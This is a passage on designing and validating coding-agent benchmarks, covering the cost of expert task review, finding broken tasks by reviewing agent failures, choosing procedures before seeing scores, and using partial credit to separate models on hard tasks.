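Expert review of every task may be too expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites a figure of about $100 and 1.05 hours per programming task, or $50,000 for 500 tasks. In the example of 500 tasks with 25 broken ones, reviewing only the stronger agent's 49 failures would cost $4,900 and cover every impossible task. The developers of Terminal-Bench similarly examined leaderboard runs to find defective tasks for version 2.1, according to *Benchmarks as Software*. Reviewing failures won't find a checker that accepts wrong solutions, so the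 cheaper control submissions should still cover every task.

Coverage fits best between these two steps. If developers choose the procedures before they see any scores, they can't later drop one just because the leading agents tie on it. When a task proves invalid, they can replace it with another that uses the same procedure, or list the procedure as missing if they can't find a valid one. They can then select difficult tasks within each procedure based on the failures of several models, and keep other models out of the selection.

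Selecting tasks for difficulty last can still leave some that hardly any agent completes. Partial credit helps distinguish agents on such tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full marks in only 1.0–3.8% of their runs, so their pass/fail scores would have been almost equal. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.
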